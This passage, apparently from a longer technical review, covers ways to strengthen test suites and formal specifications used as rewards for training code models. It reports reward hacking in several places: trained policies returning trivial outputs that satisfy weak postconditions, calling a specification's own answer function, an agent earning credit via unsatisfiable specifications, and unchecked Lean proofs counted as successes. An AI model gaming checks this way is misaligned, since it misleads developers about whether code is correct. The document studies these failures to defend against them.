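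A third agent supplies the checker. If a problem has only one answer, the agent picks a ready-made checker, such as one that allows small rounding errors. About a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers, and for these the agent writes its own checker. The system tries each checker on the sample outputs, but some checkers still reject valid answers. *AutoCode* (2025) tests its checkers more thoroughly. A language model writes 40 cases with expected verdicts, and the system uses them to choose the best of three candidate checkers.

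Wang and colleagues evaluated both versions on the 1.72 million submissions mentioned earlier, using up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs per problem. They counted the problems whose tests met minimum true-positive and true-negative rates. CodeContests+ had over 80% more such problems with about 25 tests per problem than the original had with about 101, and almost twice as many with 98. Much of the improvement came from accepting correct programs that the original tests had rejected.

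### Aiming tests at likely faults

Random inputs alone miss many faults, so the method in *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of input. The researchers used it to build HardTests, a set of 26,600 contest problems. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, then a generator for random inputs within the problem's limits. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as YES and NO, it writes a separate generator for each so that the tests cover them all. Finally, it describes several flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that should break them.

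The next table shows what each kind of input adds. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B generated the programs, and official tests or contest judges determined which were correct. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels. TACO is an older dataset with test inputs written directly by a language model.

| Test suite | Accepted programs that were correct | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
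| HardTests, small inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| Plus random inputs or inputs for each answer | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| Plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 91.7% |

The inputs aimed at flawed solutions added 14.5 points to the share of accepted programs that were correct, while rejecting almost no additional correct programs. On human submissions, this share was slightly lower with HardTests than with TACO (79.1% compared with 81.5%), although HardTests accepted more of the correct programs. He et al. attribute this partly to wrong human programs timing out less often than the models' wrong programs (14.9% compared with 30.0%), so large inputs caught fewer of the human mistakes.

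Mutation testing measures a suite by its mutation score, the share of mutants that it rejects. Take the corrected version of `best_stretch`, in which `best` starts at `numbers[0]`, and make one change at a time:

| Change | Result for 4, −6, 5, 2 (should be 7) | Result for −1 (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start `best` at 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace `max(current + x, x)` with `current + x` | 5 | −1 |
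| Replace it with `max(current + x, 0)` | 7 | 0 |
| Replace it with `x + max(current, 0)` | 7 | −1 |

The test with the longer list runs every line but rejects only one mutant. Adding a test with the list [−1] rejects two more. The last change produces an equivalent program, which is correct for every input, so any test that rejected it would be wrong, and a developer should leave it out of the score.

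In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used mutants to strengthen the tests for 100 large changes to real software, each based on a written proposal. To make each mutant, they altered one requirement in a proposal, such as a default value or a limit, and had a language model change the official solution to match. Each mutant had to pass the regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. The original tests for the new behaviour rejected 1,031 of 1,688 mutants, a mutation score of 61.1%. Coding agents then wrote 622 tests against the surviving mutants and 132 to reach code that few tests had run. With these additions, the suites rejected 1,620 mutants, or 96.0%.

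The new tests had to check public behaviour and could not depend on internal names, which guards against the kind of false negative that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But the agents saw the surviving mutants while writing the tests, so 96% probably overstates how well the suites would catch other faults. A set of mutants hidden from the agents would give a better estimate.

Nearly correct programs are another source of targets. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) start with CodeContests+ and have a language model write faulty solutions. They keep those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, and only one program for each pattern of results. The model then writes tests to break these programs. Many tests reject the same programs, so the system groups similar tests and selects some from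 every group. One weakness is that the filter discards wrong programs that pass all the existing tests, which are the programs that most need a new test.

Property-based testing states a rule that must hold for every valid input and lets a tool search for an exception. For the stretch-sum task, reversing the list must not change the answer. But the faulty scan obeys this rule, since it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers in either direction. A stronger rule is that the program must agree with a slow but simple solution. Comparing two programs in this way is called differential testing. The Python tool Hypothesis can do both:

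```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def slow(numbers):
    n = len(numbers)
    return max(sum(numbers[i:j])
               for i in range(n) for j in range(i + 1, n + 1))

@given(st.lists(st.integers(-100, 100), min_size=1, max_size=10))
def test_same_answer(numbers):
    assert best_stretch(numbers) == slow(numbers)
```

When Hypothesis finds an input that fails, it looks for a simpler one that also fails, which here would normally be the list [−1]. The slow solution is practical only for short lists, so speed tests need expected outputs from a fast solution.

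### What stronger suites did for training

Each comparison below is between two training runs that used the same model and problems but different sets of tests. In all runs, the reward depended on passing every test. The scores are pass@1 on parts of LiveCodeBench.

| Tests compared | Model | Problems evaluated | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests and CodeContests+ | Qwen2.5-32B | Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
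| | | Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| | | Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| TACO and HardTests | Qwen3-4B | 105 problems | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| CodeContests+ and Zhang and colleagues' tests | Qwen3-32B | August 2024 to January 2025 | 65.4% | 67.8% |

The stronger tests gave better results in every row, but by no more than 2.6 points. The CodeContests+ experiment favoured the new tests, because Wang and colleagues used problems on which those tests had scored at least 90% for both rates. In the HardTests experiment, the model scored 38.5% before training, so training with TACO's tests made it slightly worse. The final difference between training with HardTests and with TACO was about three problems. The gap was wider with ten attempts per problem, where the model solved 64.8% after training with HardTests and 57.1% with TACO.

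Zhang and colleagues also compared several ways of building tests, using about 40 tests per problem for each. Tests built with the HardTests method led to a score of 65.3%, and those from CodeContests+ led to 65.4%. Tests that a language model wrote directly and then corrected with a reference solution did just as well, at 65.8%. More elaborate methods therefore don't guarantee a better policy, at least with few tests per problem. Hardening SWE-Gym's tests also made no clear difference.

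Zhang and colleagues' headline gain of about 3 points also comes partly from a small reward for passing some of the tests. This partial credit added 0.6 points with their validated tests and 1.2 points without the validator, which suggests that partial credit partly makes up for invalid tests that reject correct programs.

### Writing tests from a specification alone

New software has no correct solution to supply expected outputs, so an agent must work them out from the specification. TestSuiteBench measures this ability on command-line applications. The best agent's test suites rejected only 55.5% of mutants. When Egashira and colleagues asked the agents to write the applications themselves, Claude Opus 5's programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests and GPT-6 Astra's passed 92.7%. The agents could therefore follow the specifications but often failed to write thorough tests for them.

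Uncertainty about the right output explains little of why tests miss wrong programs. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Combining three agents' test suites gave a mutation score of 59%, compared with 54% for the best single agent.

Some tests used the right input but checked too little of the output. One application writes completion scripts for different command shells, and a mutant of it wrote a Zsh script when the user asked for an Elvish one. Opus's test requested an Elvish script but only checked that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, so the mutant passed.

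The mutants may be harder to catch than typical bugs, because the benchmark favours mutants that only one reference test rejects. But the specifications are unusually detailed. On 30 applications, replacing them with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's mutation score from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### Training a model to write tests

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write tests. A useful test must be both sound (correct programs pass it) and discriminating (some wrong programs fail it), so the reward has to encourage both.

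*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. CURE doesn't need a reference solution, but it does need trusted tests to decide which programs are correct. A model-written test that accepts all the correct programs earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.

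Suppose six of the programs are correct and ten are wrong:

| New test | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Difficult case with the right answer | 6 | 3 | +7 |
| Wrong answer that some faulty programs also give | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Wrong answer that no program gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler reward gives 1 to any test that accepts all the correct programs, no matter how many wrong programs it also accepts. On Qwen2.5-14B, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests after training with the simpler reward and 36.5% after training with CURE's. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, CURE raised the share of correct tests by 37.8 percentage points on average and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points.

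Tests written by a CURE-trained model can also serve as a reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter tester to train Qwen2.5-14B for 150 steps, and the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. The tester itself was trained with trusted tests, so this approach still needs them, but at an earlier stage.

Xu and colleagues use a reference solution and teach the two qualities one at a time. The same model writes the programs and the tests. In the first stage, it earns a reward for a test if the reference solution produces the expected output and the test doesn't copy an example from the problem. In the second stage, the test must also make a particular wrong program fail.

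Starting with the second stage gives the model too few successes to learn from. Suppose 20% of its tests are sound and 10% of those expose the chosen fault. Only 2% of tests then earn a reward, so 72% of groups of 16 contain no success. If the first stage raises soundness to 75%, then 7.5% of tests earn a reward and only 29% of groups contain no success. Xu and colleagues switch stages at about 75% soundness, which a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached after 200 steps and a 7-billion-parameter model after 40.

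With this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 28.6% to 37.0%, compared with 32.1% from imitating a larger model's programs and tests. When the trained model wrote 32 programs per problem and chose among them with its own tests, it solved 48.8%. The experiment shows that practice in writing tests can help a model write and choose programs. Rewards for programs still came from the dataset's tests, though, so it remains untested whether the model's own tests would make a good reward.

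### When the tester is wrong too

Wrong expected outputs do the most harm when the coder makes the same mistakes as the tester. Suppose both wrongly allow an empty stretch in the stretch-sum task. The tester then gives 0 as the expected output for the list −1, so the faulty scan passes the test and the correct program fails.

Wang, Yang and colleagues give a condition for when such tests still favour correct programs. Let u be the share of tests with the right expected output. Let a be the chance that a wrong program passes one of these tests, and b the chance that it passes a test with the wrong expected output. If correct programs pass exactly the correct tests, a correct program gains a lead over a wrong one of

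u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b

per test, on average. If this number is positive, adding independent tests makes the correct program increasingly likely to pass the most tests. If it is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program increasingly likely to win.

Suppose 70% of tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 90% of the correct tests and 5% of the incorrect ones. A correct program passes all the correct tests and none of the incorrect ones, so its pass rate is higher by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.055. If the tester and coder share a misunderstanding and the wrong program passes 30% of the incorrect tests, the difference becomes −0.02, which means the wrong program scores higher.

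Problems with only YES or NO answers are especially risky. A test with the wrong expected answer accepts exactly the programs that answer wrongly, so b = 1 − a if the inputs are equally difficult. The lead is then (1 − a)(2u − 1), which is positive only if more than half the expected answers are right. With long numerical outputs, two independent mistakes rarely match, so a much less accurate tester can still be useful.

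Having a different model write the tests may reduce shared errors, but models trained on similar data can misread a problem in the same way. Running a trusted solution to get the expected answers avoids mistakes the tester might make in working them out. *Solvita* (2026) instead uses a checker to verify the output directly, and favours modest-sized cases when exact certification matters.

### What stronger tests cost

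With 512 rollouts per training step and 100 tests each, a full check takes 51,200 program runs per step. Stopping at the first failure saves time on wrong programs, but correct ones must still run every test. Wang and colleagues report that running the tests can take about as much computation as updating the model. Their evaluation of CodeContests and CodeContests+ took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. Writing the tests can be much cheaper. GPT-4o cost He and colleagues an average of $0.23 per problem.

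In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, without running a new test, whether it would run successfully, cover more code and reject more mutants. The model's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 out of 1. That may be accurate enough to choose which tests to run first, but using the predictions as a reward would bring back errors that the policy could learn to exploit.

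Each added test can also reject a correct program. Zhang and colleagues' validator rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but a manual check found that about 10% of the tests it accepted were invalid. If these were spread evenly and each rejected every correct program, only 1.5% of 40-test suites would be usable. The model still improved, which suggests that the invalid tests are concentrated in certain problems or reject only some correct programs. Either way, developers need to check whole suites on correct programs, because even a low error rate per test can make a suite unusable.

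Tests also become less useful as the policy improves, because more of its remaining mistakes are ones the tests miss. Xu and colleagues address this when training their tester by taking the wrong programs only from recent training steps. A developer who updates the reward tests in the same way needs a separate, fixed suite to measure progress, because a fall in the average reward could mean either that the policy got worse or that the tests got harder.

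## Replacing tests with machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input, including those that a test suite leaves out. The programmer writes a formal specification of what the program must do, and an automatic checker confirms that the program meets it. Dafny is a programming language designed for this, and Verus is a tool for checking Rust programs in the same way. Lean is a proof assistant for both mathematics and programs.

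### What the programmer has to write

Here is the earlier hexagonal-number function in Dafny, with the correct formula:

```dafny
method Hexagonal(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (2 * n - 1)
{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant total == i * (2 * i - 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    total := total + 4 * i - 3;
  }
}
```

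The `requires` line is a precondition, which limits the inputs. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. Together they form the specification. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, facts that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass.

The invariants let Dafny check the loop by induction. At the start, `i` and `total` are both 0, which fits the formula. If `total` equals i(2i − 1) before a pass, the pass adds 4i + 1, which gives (i + 1)(2i + 1), the formula's value for i + 1. When the loop ends, `i` equals `n`, so the postcondition holds. The loop must end because n − i falls by one on each pass.

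Dafny turns these steps into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true, and passes them to an automatic solver. If the loop adds `2 * i - 1` instead, as the faulty version did, the induction step fails and Dafny rejects the program. Verus works similarly but accounts for Rust's limits on integer size, so a 32-bit version would also need a precondition that `n` is at most 32,768. In Lean, a person or model usually writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

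By Rice's theorem, no such tool can decide whether every program is correct. Without the second invariant, the function would still be correct, but Dafny would reject it because the solver could not determine what the loop had computed. A proof checker used as a reward therefore produces false negatives when it rejects correct programs whose proofs are incomplete.

### Specifying a sort

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification says only that the output must be in order:

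```dafny
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output|
            ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so the postcondition holds for every input. Some obvious repairs still leave gaps:

| The output must be in order and ... | A wrong program that still passes |
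|---|---|
| (nothing else) | Return an empty list |
| have the same length as the input | Return that many zeros |
| contain the same values | Turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
| be a rearrangement of the input | None |

In Dafny, the last condition is `multiset(output) == multiset(input)`, which requires each value to occur as often in the output as in the input. This completes the specification for sorting numbers. If the task is to sort products by price, the specification's author must also decide whether products with equal prices may change order.

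Here the false positive comes from the specification instead of the tests, because the proof is valid but the specification requires too little. A weak specification can even be worse than a small test suite, since a single test on the list 2, 1 would have rejected the empty output. Gupta and Joshi therefore include proof checkers among the verifiers with false positives, although an earlier survey had argued that a policy cannot trick a proof checker.

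### Testing the specification

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used tests to look for such gaps. Their benchmark has 1,006 contest problems, each with a specification, a Rust program and a proof that Verus accepts. The researchers wrote the first 91 by hand. A coding agent drafted the rest, and at least two experts reviewed each one. Every program also had to pass the contest site's judge, so a proof that it met its specification was good evidence that the specification did not rule out correct answers.

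Checking whether a specification also excludes wrong answers is harder. To test this, Xie and colleagues produced wrong outputs by running mutated programs and by altering correct outputs directly. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects an output. Any postcondition that accepts a wrong output is incomplete.

One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is absent. The original postcondition also accepted −9 and −8, because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions and found 60 incomplete ones. Including those found by human reviewers, 132 specifications (13.1%) needed correction. Some errors may remain, since neither method is exhaustive.

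The next table shows how often models succeeded on one attempt. For the proof column, they received a correct program and specification and only had to add the proof.

| Model | Program | Specification | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

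These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and many of their failures were errors in Verus's unfamiliar syntax. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate on proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten, with Verus's error messages available in each round.

Claude Opus 4.7's answer to the problem about positions shows why the specification needs a separate check. The model wrote a correct binary search and Verus accepted the proof, but the only postcondition was that the result has two elements, so a program that always returned 0 and 0 would also have satisfied it.

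### Errors in published formal benchmarks

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean programming tasks adapted from HumanEval, and found errors in 80 of the reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "and" where they needed "if ... then". Suppose a specification should require that, for every number i, if i is a position in the list then the element there is positive. With "and", it also requires every number to be a position in the list, which no program can satisfy. Other mistakes made specifications too weak. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 34 of the faulty tasks, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right.

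CLEVER also asks models to write their own specification and prove it equivalent to the reference. Two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, and Claude earned credit this way on two tasks. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) had earlier tested CLEVER's specifications automatically and found only 18 faulty ones. It also found 16 faulty specifications among the 189 in VERINA, another Lean benchmark.

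Mathematical benchmarks have similar problems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof of the fault. The versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless, so these totals are not error rates.

Some statements were vacuous because their assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed. Others were wrong because Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. In GRPO, an unprovable statement produces groups of attempts with no successes, while one that is too weak lets trivial proofs earn reward.

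Careful human review can miss such errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had translated into Lean and reviewed. Later checks by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found translation mistakes in 11 of them, and the researchers fixed these mistakes before release.

### Training with a proof checker as the reward

A policy can exploit a weak specification that the task gives it, or weaken a good one itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a 2026 thesis, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 618 contest problems translated into Dafny. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned nothing if the policy had changed the specification or told Dafny to skip the proof, but the policy still exploited weak specifications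 that the tasks gave it.

The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but some of the programs saved during training did almost nothing. One problem, about packing cowbells, had the postcondition `result >= 0`, and the model's program returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The thesis examined saved outputs for only five problems, too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

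The next run used only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had rated as faithful to their descriptions, not too revealing and not trivial. This left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks in a wider collection. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Removing loopholes may not explain all of the drop in scores from the previous run, because the tasks and output format also changed.

A third run let a 30-billion-parameter model revise its program after reading Dafny's error messages. The share of held-out tasks it verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 32.5%. This run used a larger model as well as feedback, so the thesis cannot separate the effects of model size and feedback.

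Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give credit for partial proofs. Before an attempt, their system counts the obligations of each kind c that the task requires, N_c. If e_c of them fail, the score for that kind is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

and the total is a weighted average of these scores. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks, such as array bounds, have weight 0.5. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety checks, and one postcondition fails. The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. Fixing the counts in advance stops the policy from earning credit for easy obligations of its own, such as the invariant `true`.

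A complete proof earns another 2 points. The model loses 1 point and this bonus for changing the specification, and 3 points for assuming what the program should prove. Either violation therefore leaves a proof scoring below a partial proof that follows the rules. The next table gives the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model verified.

| Training | Add a proof to given code | Write code and proof |
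|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward only for a complete proof | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward for partial proofs | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In the last two rows, a separately trained model also helped finish proofs when the policy wrote the code. Without this help, the partial-proof reward still reached 88.7%, so the helper does not explain the lead. For every method, Ma and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out tasks, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

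Partial credit helped far more with proofs than with tests, possibly because each proof obligation covers all permitted inputs, so meeting one more is more likely to be real progress than passing one more test.

The model also improved on Verus tasks, from 17.2% to 36.6%, although it had trained only on Dafny. But DafnyBench scores depend on the quality of the benchmark's specifications. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) checked whether the specifications in earlier benchmarks fully matched their programs' behaviour, and DafnyBench had the lowest share that did. Freezing a specification prevents the policy from weakening it but doesn't fix existing gaps.

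A proof can also leave a gap when it covers a model of the software instead of the software itself. In SWE-Proof, the agent proves a small Python program that captures the behaviour a GitHub issue requires. After training, the 35-billion-parameter model proved every held-out program. Ma and colleagues then trained it to write a patch for the real project as well, though nothing in the proof connects the small program to the patch. It reached 88.1% on the proofs, but only 72.5% of its patches passed the project's tests.

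The risk of weak specifications is greatest when the model being trained writes them. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write specifications for existing Dafny code. It measured separately whether a specification passed the verifier and whether it was stronger than the reference, and reinforcement learning increased the share that met both criteria. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for `ensures true`, which promises nothing, or `requires false`, which permits no inputs. That rule alone would not catch a weak specification such as `result >= 0`, so the reward also uses tests to measure how complete a specification is.

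### What a functional proof leaves out

A specification can describe a program's output completely without limiting its running time. A program that tries every ordering of a list until it finds a sorted one meets the full sorting specification, but for 20 different numbers it may have to try up to about 2.4 quintillion orderings. Dafny would require a proof that the search ends, but not that it ends soon. Memory use is also unlimited unless the specification's author states a limit.

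Formal specifications may lead models to write slower code. When Xie and colleagues gave models the specification as well as the problem description, 42 of Claude Opus 4.7's 1,006 programs timed out. Time-outs were negligible when models received only the description. The models may have translated conditions such as "for all i and j" directly into nested loops.

Information leaks are harder to specify. A password check that stops at the first wrong character always gives the right answer, but its running time reveals how many characters were correct. An ordinary postcondition describes a single run, but a specification that rules out this leak must compare runs with different passwords and require that an attacker cannot tell them apart.

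Dafny and Verus automatically check array bounds, which covers one of the memory errors that tests often miss. But they don't protect against errors in code they haven't verified. Verus lets a programmer mark a function as trusted, and then accepts its specification without checking the body. Xie and colleagues forbade this in their benchmark, but most real programs call libraries that nobody has verified. Programs also run on an operating system and a processor, and the proof's guarantee depends on both working correctly.

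The checking software can fail too. Lean's `native_decide` command speeds up some proofs by running compiled code, so users must trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Compiler bugs have allowed people to "prove" false statements this way. Another bug, since fixed, let Lean report success for proofs that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning. They recommend a separate tool, comparator, which checks proofs against a short list of permitted axioms and rejects commands such as `native_decide`.
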